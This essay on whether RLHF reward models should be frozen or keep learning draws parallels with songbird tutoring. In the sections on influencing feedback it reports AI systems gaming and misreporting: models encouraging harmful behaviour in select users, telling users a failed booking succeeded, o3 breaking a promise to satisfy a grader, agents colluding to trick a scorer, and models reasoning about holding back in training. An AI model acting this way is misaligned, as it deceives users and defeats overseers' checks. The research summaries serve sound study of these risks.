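While a reward model is still learning, the policy can change what it is rewarded for, because its outputs become the next training examples and may affect the people who judge them. The reward model can also drift for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as raters getting tired. If changing the feedback is easier than doing the task well, training can favour changing the feedback. Freezing the reward model prevents this, but then nobody can correct the reward model during training.

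If the circuit that stores the tutor's song doesn't learn from a young finch's own voice, the finch can do little to change the standard for his song, beyond any choice he has over which adult to copy.

### Choosing a reward by choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function, the rule for valuing outcomes, while trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking is the easier goal, so the child can earn a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's.

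Suppose the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If "banker" brings more reward, a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, but has determined its own reward by choosing which parent to ask.

The child will even accept a penalty to do this. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under both reward functions, because the child loses that point whether they become a banker or a doctor.

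Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out this kind of behaviour to different degrees. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent can only discover them. If h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and w is a possible state of the world, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions can change what it knows about the world, but not which reward function is right in a given world.

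Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires only that the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence that only reveals the truth to shift its beliefs in a direction the agent has chosen. If the child thinks there is a 50% chance that banking is right, and asking only reveals the truth, the child's average belief after asking is still 50%.

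The career example can have both properties, only the weaker one or neither, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, but the child doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable, so also unriggable | None |
| Either answer, each equally likely and independent of the other's | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if they disagree, but the child can't predict how |
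| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career predictably |

A chess example shows why the middle case isn't harmless. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point when the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose. A developer who checked only how often each reward function came up would not notice the problem.

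Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function and therefore the same best behaviour. Constructing it may require a larger set of possible worlds and some strange reward functions. In the middle row of the table, for example, the constructed reward when both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The equivalence doesn't make an unriggable process safe, because the chess agent's uninfluenceable counterpart also loses on purpose.

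### Rewarding what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect what was written. A policy trained on a frozen reward model is in the same position. If the agent is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

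To apply this generally, developers choose a default policy and work out what reward function would have resulted if the agent had followed it. In the career example, the default could be to ask the mother. The right career is then the one she would name, whichever parent the agent actually asks.

The experiment used a grid of 4 by 3 squares. Money lay one step north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father was one step away and the mother two. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope gave 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracted 0.1. The standard agent valued the two reward functions equally until it heard its first answer, which it then adopted. The table shows the reward each agent's best policy received, judged by the mother's answer.

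| Parents' answers | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent | What the standard agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | Visited the mother for an answer it could already predict |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 | Avoided both parents and took the money |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 | Asked the father because he was nearer |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asked the father, as the counterfactual agent also did |

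The second row is the most worrying because the standard agent could keep counting half of the money's 10 points by not asking, even though either parent would have told it that money was worth nothing. The third row is weaker evidence because judging by the mother's answer assumes that she is right when the parents disagree.

In RLHF, developers would need to know what raters would have preferred if they had never read the policy's answers, but nobody observes this. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) discusses the risk that a language model might manipulate people into giving it better feedback. It notes that the proposed remedies either require reasoning that is hard to implement or limit the user's ability to correct a wrong reward.

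That limit may be unavoidable. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To remove the risk entirely, developers would have to settle in advance how the reward depends on the facts, but they can't do that while they are still finding out what people want.

### Which preferences should an update follow?

The career example assumes that there is a right answer, but people's preferences change, and the system may be part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A reward model frozen after her first request would favour refusing, and one refitted after the second would favour ordering.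 If the assistant had learned that soothing her health worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well, Alice might be truly content with the result, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

In the next example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Under his original preferences, seeing them is worth −100 points. Once he believes in them, seeing more is worth +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third step on.

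Freezing the reward model protects Bob only if it happens early enough. If developers learn his preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories, a system trained on those preferences won't show him any. If they learn his preferences afterwards, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not end it, because Bob will express the same preference each time.

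A frozen reward model can even lead a system to change the preferences the model was learned from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and he comes to wish it had not. The system keeps encouraging him because the frozen model still rewards it for doing so.

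Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. They assumed the system knew every preference a person might have and how each could change, so the weaknesses they found in the rules can't be due to the system lacking this information.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those at the start | Can lock a person in, or lead to a life they come to dislike |
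| Those at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
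| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, so that none favours having no system | Often permits only inaction |

Learning a reward model once and then optimising it resembles the first rule. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to the third, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them can therefore change how they judge it. Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent this, since a single answer is enough to influence the rater.

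They also point out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence on Bob seems desirable. Suppose the system introduced him to a kind of music he disliked at first and later loved. Most people would be less troubled by that. A reward model fitted only to Bob's choices cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

These toy examples show only that each rule can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

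A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step. This is somewhat like the KL penalty in RLHF, but applied to the person instead of the policy. If the total limit were 0.30 on some measure of change and the limit per step were 0.05, a system that always moved as fast as it could would have to stop after six steps. Such limits would slow whatever happened to Bob, but they would restrict a good teacher just as much.

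### Screening what the learner learns from

Developers might be able to keep a reward model learning but stop it from absorbing experience that would corrupt it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that predicts how each suspicious experience would change its behaviour before it learns from it. An experience here is a single step, made up of a situation, an action, the reward received and the situation that follows. The agent screens it as follows:

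1. It compares the reward it received with its reward model's prediction. If they roughly agree, it keeps the experience.
2. If they don't, it trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores the behaviour of both copies with its current reward model and its current estimate of future reward.
4. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

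The reward model keeps learning from the experiences the agent accepts. In one task, the agent had to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gave 5 unearned points. A copy of the agent trained on this bonus kept returning for it and moved the box down. The current reward model, which had learned from a version of the task without the bonus, gave that behaviour a low score, so the agent discarded the experience. When the bonus was at the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, the agent accepted the experience.

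The comparison has to extend many updates ahead. Checking the policy after each update didn't reliably prevent reward hacking, because by the time its behaviour changed, the reward model and the critic already rated the new behaviour above the old. Developers who compare each refitted reward model only with the previous one could miss a gradual change for the same reason.

Across seven tasks, four in grid worlds and three with simulated robots, the screening agent did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents hacked the reward. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They dropped the screening, froze the reward model after its initial training and let the policy keep learning from it. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

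The frozen model failed most clearly in a task where the shortest path crossed a forbidden cell. During initial training, a supervisor was always present and the agent lost points for entering the cell. Later, the supervisor was present only half the time. With the frozen model, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. The low rewards these agents received suggest that the model was simply inaccurate, probably because it had never seen the task without a supervisor. In one of the ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until the model predicted a return far above anything achievable.

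The frozen model also failed in the other grid-world task, where stepping into a bucket made every tomato look watered. The screening agent avoided the bucket, but only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. The frozen-model agent had no use for a simulator, so the comparison isn't fair.

Screening didn't help at all without initial training on experience free of hacking. It became less reliable when the team removed two walls to open a new path, and even when they changed only the picture, by showing ten supervisors on the screen instead of one. It also can't catch an exploit that the reward model already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates of true return are never off by more than ε, the agent will reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With errors of up to 3 points, an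 experience that lowers the true return by 6 points could still get through.

The method also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Training two copies of a large language model for every surprising judgement would take far more compute. Because the agent judges each change by its current values, it is also open to the same lock-in as Bob's system. If raters changed their minds for good reasons, an agent like this might discard the judgements that reflected the change.

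The frozen baseline may be the more useful result for choosing between freezing and updating. A reward model trained on clean data was usually good enough to freeze, and it failed most clearly when the situation changed. However, a program supplied the rewards in all seven tasks, so the experiments don't show how well either method would work when the rewards come from people whose judgements the policy can influence.

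### Do language models plan to change their feedback?

A policy can influence its feedback without planning to. If some answers happen to put raters in a generous mood, those answers get better ratings and training makes them more common, even if nothing in the policy represents a rater. A policy that plans would produce such answers because it predicts their effect on the feedback. The two policies can behave identically in training, but the planning policy could change tactics as soon as it learned that the raters or their instructions had changed.

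Ordinary RLHF is more likely to produce the unplanned kind of influence. Armstrong's agents earn reward over a whole episode, including the part where they learn what the reward is. In RLHF, an answer usually earns reward only for its score on the current reward model, not for making the next one more lenient.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an unplanned case with real users at Meta. Meta trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user. Only about one message in a thousand did, often at the end of a friendly conversation. Giving this reward model a high weight in training raised hearts by 28% in a live test, but too much optimisation also produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The simplest explanation is that the reward model had learned that goodbyes attract hearts,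 and there is no evidence of planning by the policy. If Meta had then refitted the reward model on the new hearts, the update might have reinforced the farewells, because users really did give those hearts.

A model's influence on its feedback can be unplanned and still precise enough to look strategic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new ratings of the latest policy each time. In conversations resembling therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another task, the model learned to tell users that a failed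 booking had succeeded. When the team used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the policy instead learned to talk users out of booking. Collecting new feedback each round didn't help, because the policy had learned to exploit the feedback itself.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often seemed willing to deceive users for that purpose. They don't treat this as proof of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

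A better test is to change what a model believes about its feedback and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

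| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model told only about the grader might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing and acted to please them. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and the method identified that party correctly. The results for o3 therefore suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. In a separate account of training o3 and newer models, OpenAI reports that the models also reasoned more about how their tasks were graded or overseen.

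This is evidence that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader, which planning requires, but not that the model tried to change the grader or its future feedback. Two other findings from 2026 come closer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents worked together for several days to trick an evaluation's scorer. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that current models can reason explicitly about holding back during training to influence its outcome, if they have enough information about it.

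None of these studies shows a model influencing people's judgements to make the next reward model easier to satisfy. The scorer in Greenblatt's case was part of an evaluation, and Jang and colleagues had to train models deliberately before any of them resisted training successfully. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to test for such influence by leading one copy of a model to believe that its raters' judgements will train the next reward model, and another to believe that the reward model is frozen. If only the first copy tried to win the raters over, its behaviour would depend on whether it expected an update.

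## Whom should the learner learn from?

Freezing a reward model early prevents the policy from influencing it but makes mistakes in the original data harder to correct. A young zebra finch runs a similar risk because he spends weeks practising to match whatever song he has memorised. He copies most accurately from a live adult, usually the one that raised him. Females, which never sing, can also improve his copy by reacting to his practice. People who write demonstrations for a language model are like the adult he copies, while raters, who react to the model's outputs, are more like the females.

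### Live tutors and recordings

In *Comparisons of different methods to train a young zebra finch (Taeniopygia guttata)*, Derégnaucourt, Poirier and colleagues raised 62 young males without their fathers from day 10 and isolated them at day 35. From day 43 to day 100, some lived with an adult male. Others pecked a key to hear a recorded song up to 20 times a day, and the rest heard it 20 times a day whatever they did. Birds with a live tutor copied best, followed by those that pecked a key. Some key-peckers made nearly perfect copies, but none of the passive listeners did.

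The live tutors had learned from the same recordings, so the pupils in all three groups had similar songs to copy. But a live tutor could sing as often as he liked, so his pupil may have heard far more song. Chen, Matheson and Sakata (2016) controlled for this by matching how much song the birds heard. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *McGill Researchers Have Found A Critical Component To Learning A Language* describes how they tutored finches of about six weeks old for five days, with a live tutor in a neighbouring cage or a recording played through a loudspeaker. The birds then lived alone for at least two months. Those with a live tutor copied his song significantly better, and Neuroscience News reports that even one day of live tutoring helped.

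Attention probably explains part of the difference. Pupils that attended more closely to their tutor learned more, and adults sang to them with more introductory notes and longer gaps between phrases. Live tutoring also activated more of the dopamine and noradrenaline neurons involved in reward and attention. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* (Katic, Morohashi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2022) found that activity in one of the brain's attention centres rose with a real tutor but not with artificial social cues. Blocking that centre's signals to NCM, the auditory region that may hold the tutor memory, interfered with learning.

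It is less clear whether a pupil needs control over when he hears the song. *Social interactions and song learning* reports that isolated finches copied recordings no better when they pecked a key to play them than when the recordings played without a trigger, which conflicts with Derégnaucourt and colleagues' result. The paper also found that finches can copy recordings better than earlier studies had suggested. Species differ too. White-crowned sparrows learn readily from recordings, but Baptista and Petrinovich showed in 1984 that live tutors can still teach them at ages when recordings no longer work. Starlings learn from recordings when alone but only weakly when they have a companion, so company can also distract a learner.

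Young zebra finches can copy a song less completely when they hear more of it. In *Vocal imitation in zebra finches is inversely related to model abundance*, Tchernichovski, Lints and colleagues (1999) let young males peck a key to hear different numbers of song playbacks. Males that heard 40 playbacks a day, or 30 seconds of song, made a fairly complete copy, while those that heard more made a less complete one. A male raised alone with his father also copies him more completely than one raised with brothers, possibly because the brothers' imitations add to the song he hears. Tchernichovski and colleagues suggest that this effect could help keep individual birds' songs distinct. RLHF has no obvious counterpart, since reward models generally improve with more comparisons, though slowly.

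A bird that copied its model badly may still change its song later. After day 100, Derégnaucourt and colleagues moved their finches to a shared aviary and later recorded them again. The birds that had matched the model least at day 100 changed their songs the most. Across 42 birds, the match at day 100 correlated at 0.77 with how little the song changed afterwards. This held for all three training methods, including live tutoring. The team concluded that poor copies reflected inadequate tutoring rather than a lack of plasticity, although it couldn't tell whether the birds had copied the new sounds from each other or invented them.

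### How a young finch chooses his tutor

In captivity, a young zebra finch usually copies the male that raises him. If that male is a Bengalese finch, the youngster learns the Bengalese song even when adult zebra finches live in the same room. His choice depends more on who cared for him than on how suitable the song is. In the wild this rule usually works, because the male that feeds him normally sings the song of his own species.

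In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos and colleagues (2023) tested whether a young bird's liking for a song predicts how well he learns it. Twelve males lived with their fathers until about day 36. Each bird then had two keys, one more likely to play his father's song and the other more likely to play a familiar neighbour's. The birds could hear each song only 30 times a day, so a bird that preferred one song didn't end up hearing more of it.

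On average, the birds preferred their father's song between days 40 and 50, and their neighbour's between days 60 and 65. All of them ended up singing their father's song. Among the ten birds recorded as adults, differences in peak preference accounted for about 73% of the variation in how closely they copied him. Preference for the neighbour's song did not predict how well they copied the neighbour.

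But the preference might be a result of learning rather than a cause. These birds had already spent five weeks with their fathers, and those that had memorised their father's song best may have been keenest to hear it again. Two other birds could play only neighbours' songs after leaving home, and they still copied their fathers. The birds had therefore probably chosen their tutors before testing began.

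*Oxytocin receptor antagonism during early vocal learning reduces song preference and imitation* provides more direct evidence. Blocking receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social attachment, during early tutoring weakened both the birds' preference for the tutor's song and their imitation of it. But the drug may have affected each separately. Neuroscience News' *Amygdala Shapes Social Choices in Song-Learning Young Birds* reports that finches without a working amygdala, a brain region involved in social motivation, could still imitate but were less selective about whom they imitated. So a bird's ability to copy seems partly separate from his choice of tutor.

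A reward model has nothing like this choice. It fits whatever comparisons its developers supply, so the developers have to do all the selecting.

### What happens when the tutors never had one?

Young finches taught by an untutored male shift the abnormal features of his song towards normal song. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages provide insights* describes this result from Fehér and colleagues (2009). The pupils copied the number of times their tutor repeated a syllable if it was normal, but cut the repeats if there were too many. These small corrections accumulated in a colony founded by untutored birds. Hauber, Louder and Griffith (2021), in *Neurogenomic insights into the behavioral and vocal development of the zebra finch*, report that the species' typical song can develop within a few generations.

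Suppose each generation copies its tutors but removes a fraction b of the remaining difference from normal song. After n generations, a fraction (1 − b)ⁿ of the founder's difference from normal song is left. If b is 0.3 (a made-up value), that is 70% after one generation and 24% after four. With each generation, the song depends less on the founder and more on the bias that all the learners share.

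The regent honeyeater, a critically endangered Australian songbird, shows that such recovery isn't guaranteed. Zoos founded a captive population from wild nestlings in 1995 and raised the young males together, away from older birds that sang the wild song. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) reports that these birds apparently learned from one another, and that their adult songs resembled juvenile warbling. Twenty-five years later, the captive population's song was still unlike any wild type.

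Appleby and colleagues then tried to restore the wild song, starting with only two wild-born males that sang it.

| Teaching method | Young males in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 9 in the first year, 4 or 5 in the second | Failed |
| One live tutor | 13 | Failed |
| One live tutor and recordings | 4 or 5 | Songs indistinguishable from the wild song |
| Two live tutors | 4 or 5 | Songs indistinguishable from the wild song |

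In the group of 13, practising juveniles overwhelmed the tutor and often sang to one another. The oldest had also gone two and a half months without a tutor, so group size may not be the only reason for the failure. In the third year, four of the second year's successful pupils joined the two wild-born males as tutors, and together they taught 19 more birds. By the end, 42% of the zoo's males sang the wild song.

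So a learner can teach well if he first learned from a good teacher. The earlier zoo birds also learned from other captive birds, but none of those birds had heard the wild song.

### Listeners who don't sing

A young bird scores his own practice, but in some species listeners also respond to it. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* describes female brown-headed cowbirds, which don't sing but answer songs they prefer with a quick wing movement. These responses help shape what the males sing. Much like a rater in RLHF, the female responds to what the young male produces but gives him no example to copy, so he has to find out what she likes by trying different songs.

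Female zebra finches don't sing either. In *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*, Bistere, Gomez-Guzman and colleagues (2024) let young males peck a key to play an artificial song up to 40 times a day. Fifteen lived alone and 18 with an adult female. The adult songs of the males raised alone had a median similarity to the recording of 28%, compared with 46% for those raised with a female. Untutored birds score about 32% by the same measure, so most of the birds raised alone had learned little from the recording.

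When the team knew a bird's father, it also compared the bird's song with his father's and with the recording. The six birds raised alone sang more like their fathers (48%) than like the recording (20%), although they had left their fathers by day 30. The ten raised with a female matched the recording at 46% and their fathers at 37%, but the difference was not significant. A female's company therefore seems to have made the birds more willing to learn from the recording.

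Bistere and colleagues then recorded how often females called while five young males practised. The females called more often as three of the males grew older, and these males ended up with similarities of 42% to 73%. The calls didn't become more frequent for the other two males, which reached only 19% and 29%. One female lived first with a male from the successful group and later with one from the other group, so the difference between the groups wasn't just that some females were more talkative than others.

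Results from five birds can't show that the females' calls taught the males anything. Females may call more when they hear better singing. But an earlier experiment strengthens the case for feedback, because it found that visual responses from females, timed to a young male's songs, made his copy of the tutor's song more accurate. Neurons in HVC also respond to female calls while a juvenile is singing, but not while an adult is. Blindfolded juveniles also learn better with a female present, so a young male doesn't need to see her to benefit.

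In these experiments, the male still copied the tutor's song, and the female's reactions helped him do so. Raters in RLHF have a larger role, because once imitation training ends, their choices are usually the only evidence of what counts as good.

### Demonstrations in the Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues compared agents trained with and without demonstrations on nine Atari games, so their results show when a demonstrator helps a learner that also gets feedback. One expert game tester supplied three to nine demonstrations for each game. The table covers the seven games with the most informative results.

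| Game | Expert's average score | Effect of adding demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | Agents made no progress without them |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | Agents made no progress without them |
| Hero | 71,023 | Large gain |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | Better with about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 and no demonstrations |
| Pong | −8 | No significant effect |
| Breakout | 38 | No significant effect from imitation; harmful when used as labels |
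| Enduro | 641 | Harmful |

Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. An agent that acts at random in Montezuma's Revenge almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so all its clips look equally bad and an annotator's choices teach it nothing. A demonstration takes the agent to places where feedback is useful. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them.

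In Enduro, a driving game, the expert was worse than the agents. With the full set of labels, agents scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them. The training objective kept pushing the agent to rate the expert's actions above all others, even after the agent could do better. A weak demonstrator isn't always harmful, though. The same expert lost at Pong on average, but agents learned to win easily with or without the demonstrations.

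The team tried phasing out the pressure to imitate the expert. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents still depended on the expert. The right time to stop copying an expert therefore depends on whether the learner has surpassed them, and a fixed schedule doesn't adjust for that.

Ibarz and colleagues also used demonstrations to train the reward model directly. They paired each of the agent's early clips with one of the expert's and automatically recorded the expert's as better. With the full schedule, this produced 1,000 extra labels without an annotator. These labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to open a gap in the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. When demonstrations are used as labels, the demonstrator's limits affect the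 reward as well as the agent's starting behaviour.

### When raters try to teach

Some of the Atari agents learned from human annotators instead of a program. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning who were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Agents trained by the annotators did about as well as those trained by the program in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

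Part of the trouble was that the annotators tried to guide the agent. In games that were hard to explore, they preferred clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless action. Suppose annotators give one point for each step towards a ladder and ignore steps away from it. An agent that walks 10 steps to the ladder earns 10 points, while one that shuffles back and forth for 100 steps earns 50.

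The annotators also had their own ideas of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were plain mistakes, but that much error did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge.

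Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but the effect of a shared theory of how to play does not. When choosing raters, a low error rate may therefore matter less than whether they judge results or reward what they think will lead to results. This distinction can be hard to make for a language model's answers, because a rater who sees only a plan or an explanation has no outcome to judge.

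### Who rates a language model?

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Selecting people this way makes the data more consistent, but it also excludes some people who understood the task and preferred different answers.

A standard reward model doesn't distinguish disagreement between raters from uncertainty within each rater. Suppose 70% of choices favour answer A over answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores A higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The difference is the same whether every rater is unsure and picks A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

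When raters split 70/30 between two responses, developers can test whether the raters are unsure or have firm but opposed preferences by showing each rater the same pair twice. Unsure raters, who each pick the more popular response 70% of the time, would repeat their choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while raters with firm preferences would always repeat it. People may remember their first answer, so the second showing should come much later.

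The distinction matters because training exaggerates the majority's preference. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.85 points makes A almost 4,800 times as likely as B. The trained policy would almost never write B, even though nearly a third of the raters wanted it.

*Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches* found that, by contrast, a tutor's rare sounds tend to make up a larger share of his pupils' songs than of his own. Over generations, this could keep rare sounds from dying out without letting any one sound take over. A developer who wanted a similar effect could train the policy to match the proportions in which raters prefer different answers, or fit separate reward models to groups that disagree. Either choice requires records of who made each judgement, which pooling discards.

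The make-up of the rater group can even reverse which option scores higher. Suppose 70% of users prefer A, but only 40% of raters do. A then wins 40% of comparisons and gets the lower score. Weighting the raters who prefer A by 1.75 and the others by 0.5 would bring A's share back to 70%. But developers can reweight only for differences they know about and have recorded.

### Values that come with the base model

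A reward model's preferences come from its raters and, usually, from the language model that developers build it from. It starts with what that language model learned from its training text. The raters' comparisons then change it, but they can't determine its preference in every case. In the answer-length example, several curves fitted the early comparisons equally well, and which one a real reward model resembles depends partly on the language model it started from.

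Two developers could therefore use the same raters and the same comparisons, start from different language models, and freeze reward models with different values. The difference would be clearest on questions that the raters rarely encountered. Researchers could test this directly by fitting reward models from several base models to one set of comparisons, finding the new answers that the models score most differently, and asking people to judge those answers.

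A young finch also fills gaps in what he learns with inborn biases, and in Fehér and colleagues' experiment these corrected flaws in the tutor's song as he copied it. But those biases evolved in a species whose males depend on song to court females. Nothing comparable ensures that a base model's biases match what people want, so filling gaps with them could as easily make a reward model worse.

The risk grows when models learn from other models. Developers already use language models to write demonstrations and judge answers because they are cheap and fast. Suppose each generation of models learns from the last but moves 10% of the remaining distance towards a bias they all share (a made-up figure). After five generations they have moved 41% of the way, even if the first generation learned from excellent raters. The same arithmetic applies to the finch colony, but there is less reason to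 trust where the models end up.

Fresh human judgements limit the movement but don't eliminate it. If each generation is also pulled 30% of the way back towards people's standard, the chain settles a quarter of the way from that standard to the shared bias. The honeyeaters are a loose parallel. Once wild-born males had taught captive birds the wild song, those birds could pass it on, and Appleby and colleagues kept the wild-born males teaching alongside their former pupils.

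### Skill, representativeness and diversity

Choosing raters for skill makes sense when a question has a right answer. Suppose an expert judges medical claims correctly 90% of the time and an ordinary rater 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine ordinary raters is right only 73% of the time, even if their errors are unrelated, so the expert is the better choice.

Skill does not give raters authority over what people want. A doctor may know a treatment's risks better than a patient does, but not how much risk the patient should accept. Raters who judge preferences therefore need to represent the people affected. But a single comparison often covers both accuracy and preference. A rater who prefers the more cautious of two medical answers may think it is more accurate or may simply value caution, and the recorded choice is the same. If developers ask about accuracy and preference separately,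 they can use different raters for each.

This conflict worsens as models improve. Fewer people can find the errors in a strong model's work, so a pool chosen for skill becomes smaller and less like the public. The Atari expert is an example of a later stage of the same problem, when the learner is better than the demonstrator and copying him lowers its score.

A diverse sample covers many kinds of people or behaviour, but need not include them in proportion to their numbers. In a representative sample of 1,000 raters, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 10 members. An estimate of the share of that group who prefer an answer could easily be wrong by 16 percentage points. Recruiting 200 of them reduces the typical error to about 3.5 points, but the raw sample then overrepresents the group twentyfold. Developers can weight the responses to correct for this when they want an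 overall average, and leave them unweighted when they want to know what the group prefers.

Using a more diverse group of teachers can also conflict with choosing skilled ones. Honeyeaters taught only by live tutors sang more like their own tutor than like the average wild bird, so a single good teacher passed on his peculiarities too. More teachers would dilute those peculiarities, but a zoo with only two suitable males can't add more without accepting worse singers. A developer with a handful of trusted specialists faces a similar choice between relying on those few and adding less skilled people.

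Even a representative song can go out of date. When Appleby and colleagues began, the song they taught was the most common one at the planned release site. It has since effectively disappeared from the wild, where males now sing a version with half as many syllables. This simpler song would represent the living population better, and teaching it might help released males find mates sooner. The team kept the traditional song because it thinks the simpler one may be a symptom of the population's decline, and because released birds now make up a growing share of the wild population.

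## Does the songbird case support freezing early?

A young zebra finch memorises a song and then practises against that memory for weeks, which looks like a natural precedent for freezing a reward model. Written out, the argument is:

1. Young birds fix a learned template early.
2. They then learn to sing well by trial and error against it.
3. A reward model resembles the template in the respects that matter.
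4. So developers should freeze reward models early.

The two claims about birds are roughly true of zebra finches. The comparison with reward models is much weaker, and most of the objections concern it.

### How early does the template become fixed?

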